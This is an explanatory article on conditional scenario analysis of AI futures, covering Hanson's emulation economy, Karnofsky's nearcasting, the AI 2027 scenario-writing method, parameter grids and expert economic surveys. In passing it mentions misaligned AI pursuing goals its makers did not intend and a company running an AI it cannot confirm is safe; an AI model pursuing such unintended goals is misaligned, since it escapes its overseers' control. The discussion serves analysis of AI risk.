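# Conditional analysis of specific AI futures: how it informs priorities and when a scenario is relevant

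## What is a conditional analysis of an AI future?

A conditional analysis of an AI future is an attempt to work out what would follow if stated assumptions about the development of artificial intelligence held. The analyst does not claim that they will hold. An economist, even one who doubts this will happen, might assume that software can do every office job by 2035 and ask what then happens to wages and tax revenue. Researchers, charitable funders, AI companies and governments use these analyses to help decide which problems to study and which dangers to prepare for.

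A conditional analysis usually produces a scenario, meaning a described course of future events, or a state of the world, that fits the assumptions. Hudson Institute's *The Use of Scenarios* defines a scenario as "a hypothetical sequence of events that could lead plausibly to the situation envisaged". A forecast is a claim about what will happen, with a stated or implied probability, and a forecaster who gives 90% to an event that never occurs loses credibility. A conditional analysis is wrong if the consequences would not have followed from the assumptions, and this error may never be discovered if the assumptions don't come true.

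### The probability of a story and of its parts

Let A be the claim that by the end of 2030 AI systems can do all the work of AI researchers without human help. Let B be the claim that by the end of 2032 some government takes direct control of a leading AI company. Suppose, purely for illustration, that an analyst gives A a probability of 20%, and gives B a probability of 40% in the event that A comes true. The probability that both happen is the product:

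P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A) = 0.20 × 0.40 = 0.08

B could also happen without A. If its probability in that case is 5%, this adds 0.80 × 0.05, or 4%, so the overall probability of B is 12%.

A conditional analysis is an argument for the 40%, the probability of B if A happens. A sceptic who gives A only a 2% chance can accept the whole argument. She would then put the probability of A and B together at 0.8%, and she may decide that the matter deserves little of her time. Similarly, a critic who shows that A is unlikely has not refuted the 40%.

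The economist Robin Hanson published both conditional and unconditional estimates of how useful his book *The Age of Em* would be. The book describes a society of whole brain emulations. Each emulation is software that reproduces the working of a particular human brain closely enough to behave as that person would. Hanson expected his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions held, and at least 10% without that condition (quoted by Anders Sandberg in *How much should we spread out across future scenarios?*). If both figures were exact, and the book were useless wherever its assumptions fail, the chance of the assumptions holding would be about one in three. Hanson gave the precise scenario in the book much less than one chance in a thousand.

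The probability drops because each added detail is one more thing that has to come true. A detail can never make the whole scenario more likely, and it nearly always makes it less likely. If the example of A and B gains ten more details, each with an 80% chance given everything before it, the probability falls from 8% to less than 1%. The added details may well make the story more convincing, and people who judge the more detailed story to be more likely are making a mistake that psychologists call the conjunction fallacy.

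Planners want details because nobody can prepare for a scenario as vague as "AI becomes very powerful". If the scenario is that a rival state has stolen a company's most capable model and is now three months behind, an official can ask which agency would have noticed the theft and what the law would let that agency do next. According to Hudson Institute, analysts who stay with abstractions tend to do so because no one set of details seems to deserve more attention than the others, but working through even a few arbitrary cases can help a great deal.

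*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) tells a story of AI overtaking human ability within a few years. The team made it as concrete and quantitative as they could, openly accepting that it would depict one future among many. Co-author Eli Lifland explains in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview, that vague claims are more likely to be true, but specific hypotheses have value even when each is improbable. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10% or 20% to the particular goals that the AI systems in the story adopt. While filling in the details, the team also tried to write a happy ending that did not depend on solving the safety problem in two or three months, but could not find geopolitical assumptions that made it believable. This is weak evidence about the world, since the writers may have lacked imagination, but they could not have discovered the problem by only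 claiming that a slowdown would help.

A scenario that follows the most likely event at every step leaves out unlikely events, even when at least one is likely to happen over the whole period. In Lifland's example, an extraordinary event has a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A writer who picks the most likely outcome for each month would always leave it out, but the chance of at least one such event over three years is about two in three.

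### Five kinds of work

A forecast on its own only assigns probabilities to outcomes. For example, Scott Alexander reports in *Introducing AI 2027* that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an intelligence explosion, a burst of very fast progress once AI systems improve themselves, was 2028. This means Kokotajlo thought earlier and later dates were about equally likely.

Scenario planners work with a set of contrasting futures instead, a practice that predates most thinking about AI. According to strategy+business, Kahn was a young defence analyst at the RAND Corporation in the late 1940s when he began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. Millett (2014), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios*, stresses that Kahn considered his scenarios strictly hypothetical and put no probabilities on them. Two planners from Royal Dutch Shell, Pierre Wack and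 Ted Newland, joined an exercise at Kahn's institute in 1967, and Shell went on to make scenarios a regular part of its planning.

Wack later claimed that the scenarios of 1972 had allowed Shell to foresee the oil price rise of 1973–74. *Ghost in a Shell* (2021), a history that draws on the company's scenario archives, says this claim began a good deal of hyperbole. Wilkinson and Kupers, who both once worked at Shell, say only that the planners had envisioned the crises "to some extent" in *Living in the Futures* (2013). In their view, the method was valuable because it broke managers of the habit of assuming that the future will look much like the present. For that purpose a scenario had to be plausible but not necessarily probable. The number of scenarios mattered too. Shell's early sets had six or seven, which was too many to keep in mind, and when the planners cut them to three, managers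 were tempted to take the middle one as the best guess. From 1989 the norm was two.

In *Scenario Planning for Strategic Decision-Making, Learning, and Managing Uncertainty*, Chermack, Crawford and colleagues (2026) still describe the typical product of scenario planning as a small set of contrasting, plausible futures. An AI example is Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, whose scenarios differ in how fast AI progresses and how many organisations control its development, and include a "Plateau" in which AI never achieves general intelligence. Any such set leaves out nearly all possible futures. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI risk, cites a study in which Kilian and colleagues listed 14 features of an AI future, with 47 possible values between them, which combine into more than 15 million scenarios. They used an expert survey and a computational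 method to reduce these to four.

Hanson's book takes a rarer approach, describing a single scenario in great detail, with parts that must all fit together. It is meant to be useful in any future similar enough to that scenario for its conclusions to help. Hanson says that futurists seem to treat this approach as taboo. Sandberg suspects that they avoid it partly because anyone who makes a single forecast can expect to be wrong.

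*AI 2027* is also a single detailed story, but it is partly a scenario and partly a forecast. Kokotajlo and colleagues aimed for predictive accuracy, but 2027 was only their modal (single likeliest) year for the arrival of AI with general human-level ability, and their medians were somewhat later. They added a note saying so in November 2025 to prevent misunderstandings. Alexander had already suggested in *Introducing AI 2027* that readers think of it as roughly an 80th-percentile fast scenario. The title makes it easy to mistake 2027 for the team's central estimate.

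Another approach is to assume that transformative AI (AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did) arrives in a world otherwise much like today's, with the companies, technical methods and governments that already exist. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, named this nearcasting. In 2022 he used it to ask how a leading company might make such a system act as its makers intended if it arrived very soon. Analysts who make this assumption don't have to guess how the world will change over decades, but their answers become less useful the more it changes before the technology arrives.

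Finally, a scenario can describe how things ought to go. In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the organisation behind *AI 2027*, published *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. *AI 2040* presents this story as a recommendation, not a prediction.

### What would happen and what should be done

Positive analysis concerns what would happen, and normative analysis concerns what people should do. *AI 2040* combines the two. Alexander explains in *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that the writers stipulate that the United States makes only good choices, while every other country behaves as they think it really would, including thwarting the United States when it has an incentive to. Whether Beijing would agree to a joint regime is therefore a positive question. The writers argue that it would, because China is behind in the race and would gain from an enforced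 tie. A reader can reject that argument and still share all of their aims. Whether the added safety is worth what people give up by waiting until 2040 is a normative question, which better prediction alone cannot settle.

"Normative" has a looser sense in the older literature on the future. *Choosing a Perspective on the Future*, from Kahn's Hudson Institute, uses it for any scenario that starts from an end point, whether one to reach or one to avoid, and works backwards to the events that might lead there. The alternative is to extrapolate from present tendencies. An analyst who works backwards from a catastrophe is therefore doing normative work in this sense, although each step is a positive claim about what could cause what. The same text defends studying quite implausible end points, such as world government or total disarmament, when they draw attention to something unlikely but very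 important.

Even a sound positive analysis does not yield advice by itself. Suppose the leading companies would cut safety testing to stay ahead if AI systems took over AI research. Whether a regulator should act today still depends on how likely that takeover is, what downsides acting would have, and how much the regulator cares about the harm.

### Why people who set priorities turn to conditional work

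In games of chance, the players know the odds or can estimate them. Hudson Institute contrasts this with a case in which the observer does not know how many dice are in play, or even what counts as winning. Much thinking about advanced AI is closer to the second case. Planners use the term "deep uncertainty" when they cannot agree on either the probabilities or the list of possible outcomes.

Convergence Analysis bases its case for scenario planning on the poor record of AI forecasts. Forecasters normally start from a base rate, the frequency of an event in similar past cases, but there are no past cases of humanity living through the arrival of transformative AI. In a large survey of AI experts, Grace and colleagues found that the answers shifted with the wording of the questions, and warned readers against treating them as a reliable guide. In a 2019 tournament on the forecasting platform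 Metaculus, predictions about AI only narrowly beat chance. Mühlbacher and Scoblic looked at a different set of AI questions and judged the platform's record to be better, though they agreed that such questions tend to be harder than most. The Forecasting Research Institute had specialists and practised forecasters debate existential risks for months, but the two groups' views on AI did not converge.

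Wack also made a more general complaint, which *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) repeats, that forecasts tend to fail when planners need them most, at the major shifts that make whole strategies obsolete. Scenarios may be no more accurate, but they let analysts make progress on one part of a problem while another part stays unsolved. An analyst with no idea when AI will replace human researchers may still know a good deal about how a finance ministry or an army reacts to a sudden shock.

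A conditional analysis leaves out how likely its scenario is, but choosing between strategies often depends on that probability. An ideal strategy would work in every scenario, as Convergence Analysis acknowledges, but most will work in some and fail in others, so somebody has to judge which scenarios are likelier. A funder might have money for one of two projects. The first does ten units of good if scenario A comes true and none otherwise, while the second does one unit of good whatever happens. If A has a 20% probability, the first project has an expected value of two units and is the better choice. At 2%, its expected value is 0.2 units, and the second project is better. The two break even at 10%. Real funders don't know the probability or the benefit this precisely, but they still have to decide when a scenario that may never happen should change what they do now.

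## How is a scenario worked out from its assumptions?

Analysts use several methods to work out what would happen in a scenario. Hanson applied textbook social science to one large assumption, while Karnofsky kept his scenario as close to the present as he could. *AI 2027* is a story worked out forward in time, one period after another. Other analysts combine the main uncertainties in a grid, or ask experts to forecast what a named scenario would bring. Each method tends to go wrong in its own way, so knowing which one an analyst used gives a reader some idea where to look for mistakes.

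### Standard social science in a strange world

Hanson's main assumption in *The Age of Em* (2016) is that engineers learn to make whole brain emulations by scanning people's brains. He adds further assumptions to make the resulting society easier to analyse, and explained several of them in an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. The book describes the society once it has settled down and mostly leaves out the upheaval before that. Hanson assumes that markets are competitive and lightly regulated, and that owners can copy, pause, erase, speed up or slow down an emulation but can hardly alter its mind in any other way. He compares these simplifications to looking for lost keys under the lamppost, which he says is what theorists usually do.

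He then takes the most basic findings of many fields, especially economics, and asks what each implies for a society of emulations. If nobody fully understands why people do something today, he assumes that emulations will do it too. For example, he expects emulations to swear because people do. The findings often leave several possibilities open. Sandberg's *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em* quotes Hanson as saying that he picks the most likely option if one clearly stands out, and otherwise tends to pick the one that is simplest to analyse. He also tries to make all his conclusions consistent with one another. The result is a baseline, which readers can vary by adding a new policy or an unexpected event.

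His conclusion about wages shows how the steps connect. Suppose, using invented figures, that an hour of a good software engineer's work sells for $60, and that an hour of an emulation of her costs $2, including hardware, electricity and a share of the cost of making the copy. A firm with the right to copy her earns $58 an hour on each copy, so it makes more copies, and its rivals copy other engineers. As the supply of engineering work grows, its price falls. Another copy is still worth making at $30 an hour, and at $10, so competition pushes the hourly wage down until it is close to the full hourly cost of a copy, which is $2 in this example.

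Human wages can stay far above the cost of keeping a worker alive because it takes over twenty years to raise and train another engineer. Copying removes that delay, so wages fall. An engineer who refuses to work for $2 an hour can't prevent this if one equally able person accepts, since copies of that person can fill every vacancy. Hanson told Fitch that whoever had spent billions on the technology would start by renting out copies of very productive people in occupations with many customers, such as software engineering and law. Copies of younger, more flexible people would soon replace them. Once this society settles, most emulations work hard for at least half of their waking hours and can barely afford to exist, and office work pays no better than manual work.

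Hanson goes on to infer emulations' values from their wages. He thinks that poverty once forced farmers to conform to strict social and religious rules, and that people became more liberal over the last few centuries because they grew rich enough to ignore such pressure. If emulations earn close to subsistence, he concludes, they will probably return to more conservative attitudes. Fitch had listed the temporary nature of today's liberal values among the book's starting assumptions, but Hanson replied that it follows from a particular theory of why values changed. A critic who rejects that theory can therefore drop the conclusion about values and still accept the one about wages.

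The wage conclusion looks much the safer of the two. Sandberg considers the economic core of the book fairly robust, because people who can copy workers can turn capital almost directly into labour, whether the workers are emulations or another kind of AI. He is less sure about Hanson's generalisations about farmers and foragers, and expects specialists to dispute many points the book treats as uncontroversial.

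Even the wage result depends on the assumption that copying is unrestricted, which Hanson made partly for convenience. A government that allowed only a thousand copies of each person, or a group of owners who agreed to limit supply, might keep wages far above $2. Sandberg suggests looking for the smallest change in the assumptions that would produce a radically different society, and an enforceable limit on copying seems a good candidate. A related problem is that Hanson chooses the simplest option whenever the most likely one is unclear. Over a whole book, these choices push the baseline towards a world that economists find easy to analyse, and the real future may not be like that.

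### Nearcasting

Karnofsky's problem was that the same action can help if AI develops one way and do harm if it develops another. If the main danger is misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its makers did not intend, then persuading the most careful company to slow down may give it time to find the fault. If the main danger is that a reckless rival builds the technology first, the same delay makes things worse. It is hard for a funder to judge which danger is greater when the technology may be decades away and may work in ways nobody has thought of. Karnofsky therefore asked what people should do if AI of this kind arrived in a world much like the present one.

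His 2022 scenario concerns an imaginary company called Magma, whose leaders have good reason to believe they can build transformative AI within about a year. Magma trains its systems much as companies did at the time. People rate an AI's behaviour on a wide variety of tasks, and the training makes highly rated behaviour more common. Nobody can tell much about what happens inside the system. Magma can also wait 6 to 24 months longer than it needs to without a less careful competitor overtaking it.

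With the setting fixed, Karnofsky could ask what Magma should do to make its AI safe and how likely those measures were to work. He also planned to ask what Magma should do with a safe system while unsure how close its competitors were. The answers are advice for a particular decision-maker at a particular moment. The analyst then relaxes the assumptions, for example by supposing that the technology takes longer or works differently, and checks which advice still holds.

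The assumptions are in slight tension. If the world has hardly changed and transformative AI is only a year away, the change must be extremely sudden. Karnofsky acknowledged this, and expected the real transition to be fast but not quite that fast. He kept the sudden version because it is easier to think about one momentous decision than about a long series of small ones. But a company deciding for the twentieth time whether to release a slightly more capable model is in a different position from Magma, and may never face a single momentous decision.

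Karnofsky modelled the name "nearcasting" on "nowcasting", in which analysts estimate things like who would win an election held today. A reader objected that the name makes the exercise sound as credible as real short-range forecasting. People who forecast elections and the weather soon find out whether they were right, and they have a record of success. The reader proposed "scenario planning absent radical transformations analysis", or SPARTA, as a more honest name. This criticism seems fair. Karnofsky hoped that analysts would learn something by repeating the exercise as the world changed, although he granted that this was not a good feedback loop. Advice that stays the same over several rounds is stable, but it could still be wrong.

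### Writing the future forward

Karnofsky's scenario is set at a single moment, whereas *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by Kokotajlo and colleagues, follows events over time. They wrote the period up to mid-2025, then the period after that, continuing until they reached an ending. Then they scrapped the draft and started again. They drew on separate research into questions such as what goals future AI systems would have, feedback from more than 100 people, and the results of about 25 tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a crisis. By their own account, they were not trying to reach any particular ending. After finishing the first ending, they added a second branch from roughly the same premises because they also wanted to show a more hopeful outcome.

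When Jasmine Sun asked how this differs from fiction, Kokotajlo said that the events in the story were the team's best guess at what would happen. Scott Alexander rewrote the text several times to make it more engaging. Kokotajlo had used the same method in 2021 for *What 2026 Looks Like*, which follows a single timeline through growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms.

The writers keep asking what happens next and whether the world is in equilibrium. AI Futures Project's *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy* defines equilibrium as a state in which every actor has already taken all the actions that best serve its interests, given what the others are doing. If a story has the United States and China sign a treaty and then simply keep it, the writer has probably forgotten that each still has reasons to cheat. While drafting a later scenario, the team wanted the two countries to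 agree to pause AI development. They realised that a robust agreement would be much harder without technology for checking compliance, much of which didn't exist yet. So they added a crash programme earlier in the story to develop it, and this changed their view of what to work on in the real world.

Some popular proposals look weaker once you work through their consequences step by step. One is that the United States should "beat China" to human-level AI. The essayist Gwern asks what it would then do with, say, a one-year lead. It could sabotage Chinese projects, license the technology to Beijing or simply enjoy the economic growth until China caught up. Anyone writing the scenario has to choose one of these, or a better option, and then say how Beijing responds.

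AI Futures Project also considers liability laws, which would make companies pay for the harm their AI does. In *AI 2027*, the leading American company is using an AI it can't be sure is safe to speed up its research fiftyfold, while a Chinese competitor is two months behind. Liability might have prevented some risky releases earlier, but it does little to help the company decide whether to switch the system off now. Advice to Magma that required a six-month delay would be no more useful here. AI Futures Project accepts that liability could matter more to someone who worries mainly about criminals misusing AI, so the disagreement is then about which scenario is more plausible.

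The tabletop exercises test whether the actors' behaviour is believable, because each participant pursues one character's goals and doesn't have to follow a planned plot. In *A crisis simulation changed how I think about AI risk*, a participant describes playing the AI system itself, in 30-minute rounds, alongside people with experience in fields such as AI and national security. The AI's abilities grew at the pace forecast in *AI 2027*. Because the exercise assumed that pace, it can't show whether progress will be that fast, though it may show how people react if it is. The facilitator also has to decide within minutes whether an unusual plan succeeds, and a different facilitator's decisions might lead to a different outcome.

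One reader of *Scenario Scrutiny* complained that the equilibrium test fails for leaders like Donald Trump, whose decisions often seem to come from ego or whim. *Scenario Scrutiny* does allow actors to misjudge or neglect their own interests, as long as the scenario makes the reason explicit. This exception is sensible, but it weakens the test because a writer can justify almost any plot turn by appealing to whim.

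A reviewer for *Inference Magazine* agreed that AI research would eventually become automatable but thought *AI 2027* relied on very generous assumptions. To him, it read like "a backwards rationalisation" for how runaway AI progress could happen. The team says it wrote the scenario forward, which is some evidence against this. But the team knew how the first draft had ended when it began the second, and writers can steer towards a familiar ending without meaning to. A finished story also doesn't show how confident its writers were at each step. AI Futures Project notes that it would be awkward to write that the government takes over the company "with 38% probability" and then carry on with the plot. The team used footnotes and expandable boxes to add some of what the narrative left out.

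### Grids of parameters

A story follows one or two paths, so analysts who want to cover more begin with strategic parameters, which are features of the world that largely determine which actions would help. Common examples are when transformative AI arrives and how hard it is to make safe. Analysts give each parameter a few possible values, and each scenario combines one value from each parameter.

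Convergence Analysis builds a small grid from two existing lists. The economist Anton Korinek considered three timelines: business as usual, human-level AI in about 20 years, and human-level AI in about 5. The AI company Anthropic considered optimistic, intermediate and pessimistic cases for the difficulty of safety. Together they give nine scenarios, few enough for a planner to test a strategy in every one. Convergence Analysis puts the usual limit for this sort of reasoning at four to six parameters. Beyond that the numbers grow very quickly. BlueDot Impact, an organisation that runs courses on AI safety, gives the example of ten parameters with five values each:

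5¹⁰ = 9,765,625 scenarios

An analyst who spent one minute on each, without sleeping, would need more than 18 years.

One way to handle a large number of combinations is to study the parameters separately. Hua and Belfield did this when they asked how well European competition law would work as AI developed. Four of their parameters had three values and one had six, which makes 486 combinations, so they mostly considered one parameter at a time. This approach misses effects that appear only when parameters are combined. A planner who looks at timelines alone may well prefer 20 years to 5, because a longer wait leaves more time for safety research. But if safety turns out to be easy, waiting mainly delays the benefits, and the shorter timeline could be better.

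Analysts can also discard scenarios. BlueDot Impact suggests removing implausible combinations, or keeping only the values that are most likely, most severe or most relevant to the strategy's users. Removing impossible pairs of values is especially efficient. For example, one company can't be far ahead of all others if anyone can download an equally capable model. Ruling out that single pair in the ten-parameter grid removes one scenario in 25, or 390,625 in total. There are 45 pairs of parameters with 25 pairs of values in each, so an analyst could check every pair of values with 1,125 judgements. Some impossible scenarios will remain, because three values can conflict even when no two of them do.

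Kilian and colleagues reduced more than 15 million combinations to four scenarios by grouping combinations as well as discarding them. They asked experts for a forecast on each parameter, then used General Morphological Analysis to find the scenarios that best captured clusters in the answers. They named each one, with names such as "accelerating change" and "shadow intelligent networks", and wrote a short narrative for it. The parts of each scenario therefore belong together in the experts' view. Convergence Analysis points out that the four scenarios are only as good a guide to the future as the forecasts behind them. It would be odd to rely heavily on those forecasts after turning to scenarios because expert forecasts of AI are poor.

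Clarke and colleagues kept all 26 of their parameters and mapped how each one influences the others and, ultimately, the risk of catastrophe. An analyst can represent a proposed policy as a change to one parameter and follow the arrows to see its effects. This is an advantage over a grid, which describes finished states of the world, so the analyst must separately work out how dangerous each one is. But drawing the map correctly takes a lot of work, and Convergence Analysis doubts that a simple causal diagram can capture something so complex and unprecedented. Like the other methods in this family, the map also can't recover a parameter that the analyst never thought to list.

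### Expert forecasts under named scenarios

An analyst can describe a few scenarios and ask many people to forecast what would happen in each, instead of working out the consequences alone. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) did this for the American economy in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Between October 2025 and February 2026 they surveyed 69 economists, 52 specialists from AI companies and policy institutes, 38 forecasters with excellent records, and 401 members of the public. The survey took about eight hours on average.

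Participants read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance programming jobs that take a person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most mental and physical tasks. The descriptions cover what AI can do, and participants had to judge how widely businesses would use it. Each person gave a probability for every scenario, a forecast for the economy under each, and an overall forecast.

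These answers have to fit together. On average, the economists gave the slow scenario a probability of 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. Their median forecasts for annual growth up to 2030 were 2.0%, 2.6% and 3.3% respectively. Weighting the forecasts by the probabilities gives:

0.386 × 2.0 + 0.474 × 2.6 + 0.140 × 3.3 ≈ 2.5

This matches the economists' median overall forecast of 2.5%. Medians across different people don't have to agree this closely, but each person's answers should be consistent, and the researchers asked participants to reconsider any that weren't.

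Under rapid progress, the median economist expected the economy to grow 3.5% a year by the late 2040s, and the AI specialists expected 5.3%. The economists also expected the share of adults who work or look for work to fall from about 62% to 55% by 2050, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of wealth, up from 71% in 2023. These are large changes, but the United States has seen comparable figures before. No group's median was close to the 30% annual growth that some writers on AI have discussed. Economists attributed their caution to the decades that electricity and computers took to raise productivity, and to shortages of energy and chips.

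The design also lets researchers ask what the experts disagree about. They can split the variance, a measure of how widely the possible outcomes are spread, into two parts:

Var(growth) = E[Var(growth | scenario)] + Var(E[growth | scenario])

The first term is the average spread of growth within a scenario, and the second is the spread between the scenarios' expected growth rates. Karger and colleagues then divided each term into individual economists' uncertainty and disagreement among them. For growth up to 2030, the shares were:

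| Source of the spread | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% |
| Disagreement among economists about growth within a scenario | 16.1% |
| Each economist's uncertainty between scenarios | 4.9% |
| Disagreement among economists between scenarios | 0.3% |

Tom Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. These results are evidence against that, since economists who assume the same AI progress still expect different growth. The last figure is tiny partly because the economists expect growth to differ little between scenarios. On their median forecasts, raising the probability of rapid progress from 10% to 50% would add only about 0.4 percentage points to a growth forecast.

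The comparison also depends on everyone having pictured the same scenario. Each description covered research, programming, creative work and robotics, so two people forecasting the effects of "rapid" progress may have pictured different AI capabilities. Their written reasons suggest that most interpreted it similarly, typically imagining faster progress in mental tasks than in robotics. Between 11% and 21% of the economists' answers, depending on the question, implied impossible probability distributions, and the researchers excluded these from the calculation. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts closer to past values. Only 147 of the 4,866 experts the researchers contacted completed the survey.

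AI may account for only part of the gap between two scenarios. Economists expected 59.2% of adults to be in the labour force in 2050 after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. The difference of 4.2 percentage points is about 11 million people, which the researchers round to 10 million lost jobs. But a world with rapid AI progress would probably differ in other ways that affect employment, perhaps in its politics or level of investment, so a government could not count on saving 10 million jobs by slowing AI down.

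Familiar statistics may become less informative as a scenario changes the world more. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a study summary from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that some participants with unusually high growth forecasts questioned whether American GDP would still be a useful measure. They wondered whether it would include economic activity in space, or whether the United States would still exist.

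## Why study a scenario that will probably not happen?

Any scenario with enough detail to plan around is improbable. If improbability were reason enough to ignore a scenario, nobody could prepare for anything specific. *The Age of Em* is harder to justify studying than most scenarios, because many readers doubt its main assumption as well as its details. Hanson spent years on the book without research funding for it. He and others have defended this kind of work with several arguments, some stronger than others.

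### Futures that resemble the scenario

Hanson's main defence is that a scenario can guide people in any future similar enough to it. He expected the book to usefully inform at least 10% of futures, or 30% if its key assumptions held. Even 10% is more than a hundred times the probability he gave the exact scenario, so almost all the benefit he claims would come in futures that differ from the book's.

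Whether he is right depends on what "usefully inform" means. On a loose reading he is almost certainly right, because the book covers wages, cities, law, war, romance and swearing, and some of its remarks will fit almost any future. On a stricter reading, the book must improve someone's decision, such as a finance minister's choice of how to tax firms that run software workers. She would have to choose better with it than with the next best source, which might be an ordinary economics textbook. To check this, someone would have to list the book's conclusions in advance, note what the textbook implies on the same points, and agree with Hanson on a judge.

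Even then, one book can't test a 10% estimate, because a book with a 10% chance of being useful will turn out useless nine times in ten. A funder could learn more from 50 such books. If every author's 10% estimate were right and the results were independent, the chance that none of the books proved useful would be 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%, so a funder who found none useful could conclude that the estimates were too high. In practice the results would not be independent, since the usefulness of all 50 books would depend on the same actual future.

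Some conclusions also hold in more futures than others. Wages could fall with many kinds of AI. Hanson also expects fast emulations to avoid travelling between cities, because an hour's flight would feel like about 40 days to a mind running a thousand times faster than ours. That conclusion assumes minds that run very fast, have to travel physically and dislike waiting. An AI that engineers built from scratch might not mind the wait. A single figure of 30% doesn't show these differences, so a reader would learn more from a separate estimate for each major conclusion, with the assumptions it needs.

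Scott Alexander, who later worked on *AI 2027*, admired Hanson's book but doubted that anyone could foresee a society in such detail. He accepted that Hanson's percentages were modest, but found it odd to read two pages about the swear words of the far future. Hanson had defended long-range forecasting with examples of past success. Alexander replied that most of those forecasts looked only 10 to 30 years ahead and gave simple quantities such as population size. The closest match to Hanson's project was a set of 28 predictions that the engineer John Watkins made in 1900 about life a century later. Alexander judged only eight of them even somewhat correct.

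Eight correct predictions out of 28 is 29%, close to Hanson's 30%. But a reader in 1900 could not tell which eight were correct, and would also have had to prepare for the wrong ones, such as strawberries the size of apples. A partly correct analysis is useful only if readers have some idea which parts to trust. Hanson helps by deriving each conclusion from a stated theory, since readers can at least judge the theory.

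Alexander had a second doubt, which applies even if emulations do arrive. Employers would have strong reasons to alter emulated minds, for example by suppressing sexual desire or keeping every worker permanently stimulated. Hanson allows for minor changes, including the suppression of sexual desire, but his emulations still fall in love, form clans and go on holiday. Alexander expected employers to make such changes early and to take them much further, until the workers no longer behaved like people. If he is right, many of the conclusions Hanson drew from human behaviour would hold only briefly, if at all.

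Hanson's percentages also leave out futures in which the analysis would mislead people. Suppose it improves decisions by 10 units in 10% of futures, worsens them by 5 units in 20%, and makes no difference in the rest. The expected gain is then:

0.10 × 10 − 0.20 × 5 = 0

The analysis would inform 10% of futures, just as he said, and still be worth nothing on balance.

### Futures that are easier to reason about

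An unlikely scenario may also deserve study because analysts can make progress on it. Sandberg argues that it is hard to say anything about a world with AI designed from scratch, but that neuroscience and economics limit what a world of brain emulations could be like.

The argument works if the difference in tractability is large enough. Suppose, with invented figures, that a year's work would settle half of the important questions about a scenario with a 5% probability, but only 2% of those about a scenario with a 50% probability. If the questions are equally important, the expected progress is:

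- 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025 for the unlikely scenario
- 0.50 × 0.02 = 0.010 for the likely one

The unlikely scenario is then two and a half times as good a subject, even though it is ten times less probable.

Some parts of a scenario can be easier to analyze than others. In a 2015 research proposal, Hanson wrote that he had said little about the transition to a world of emulations because it would probably be sudden and hard to forecast. An emulation that nearly works has little economic value, so there might be few warning signs. Ordinary software is useful long before it matches a person, so he expected the transition to be easier to forecast if AI grew out of software. An analyst who wanted to study the more tractable of the two scenarios would therefore need to know whether she was interested in the transition or the world after it.

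The tractability argument is weaker when combined with the argument about similar futures, because the results that are easiest to get from the emulation scenario often apply only to that scenario. Emulations are easy to reason about mainly because they are copies of people, and we know a lot about people. Conclusions that rely on this knowledge carry over badly to a future with some other kind of AI. The wage conclusion carries over well because it uses hardly any facts about human minds, but for the same reason an economist could have reached it without assuming emulations.

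Sandberg does see value in making people think about the future in concrete detail. Psychologists who study construal level find that people reason differently about distant, abstract matters than about near, specific ones. Hanson described the difference in *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. He said that people who think abstractly trust simple theories too much and neglect messy details, so they may be sure of a happy marriage but unsure how next week will go with a particular partner. A detailed scenario makes an analyst face those details even if the scenario is wrong. But this benefit goes mostly to whoever does the work, and a more probable scenario would provide it too.

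### A grant to study AI as ordinary software

In June 2016 Open Philanthropy, the grant-maker that Karnofsky co-founded, recommended a three-year grant for Hanson to analyse another scenario. He would assume that AI reaches human level mainly because programmers keep adding to the existing stock of software tools, with costs and benefits that follow the same patterns as before. He would also assume a multipolar outcome, in which no single actor dominates the making or use of this software. The grant totalled $277,435, including $12,910 that Open Philanthropy added in July 2017 because it had become more expensive to release Hanson from teaching at George Mason University.

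Hanson had first written the proposal for another funder, the Future of Life Institute. The proposal, included in George Mason University's *Proposal Budget Summary*, sets out a plan for each year. In the first, Hanson would collect models of what software costs to write, test and adapt, and of how much engineers' productivity varies. In the second, he would describe AI systems close to human level in terms of those models and work out the consequences. In the third, he would refine and publish the results, perhaps as a book. About 87% of the original budget was for salaries and benefits, covering part of Hanson's time and an assistant.

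In *George Mason University — Research into Future Artificial Intelligence Scenarios*, Open Philanthropy explained why it funded Hanson's project even though it did not think the scenario he would study was necessarily the most likely way for AI to develop. It expected the project to produce data and analysis that would help it think about AI more generally, and to give other people a model for studying other scenarios. It also thought Hanson's *The Age of Em* was thoughtful, although it disagreed with parts of it, and he already had an outline for the new project. No other funder seemed likely to pay for the work, and Hanson had planned to work on something else if he didn't get the grant.

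In *AI As Software Grant*, Hanson argued that a detailed economic description of software would give people a vocabulary for saying how they expect future software to differ. He challenged readers who expected a difference to state it in terms that software engineers or economists would understand. If someone predicted, for instance, that a single program would replace thousands of specialised ones, Hanson could change that part of his model and see what followed. On this view, the scenario is a baseline that can be useful even to people who reject it.

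The funder, Open Philanthropy, worried mainly that it might later judge the scenario to have been "foreseeably very unlikely", for example because advanced AI turned out to be very different from other software. "Foreseeably" matters because a funder that backs work on many scenarios has to accept that most will not happen, but it has made a mistake if it could have ruled one out before paying for the work. Open Philanthropy thought the risk worth taking because it saw value in having people analyse many possible scenarios.

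### What the grant produced

The most substantial research from this period was a study of automation, which may have been a direct product of the grant. Its abstract lists no funder, but Hanson told AI Impacts in September 2019 that he had been working on the data for the previous few years, which overlap with the grant period.

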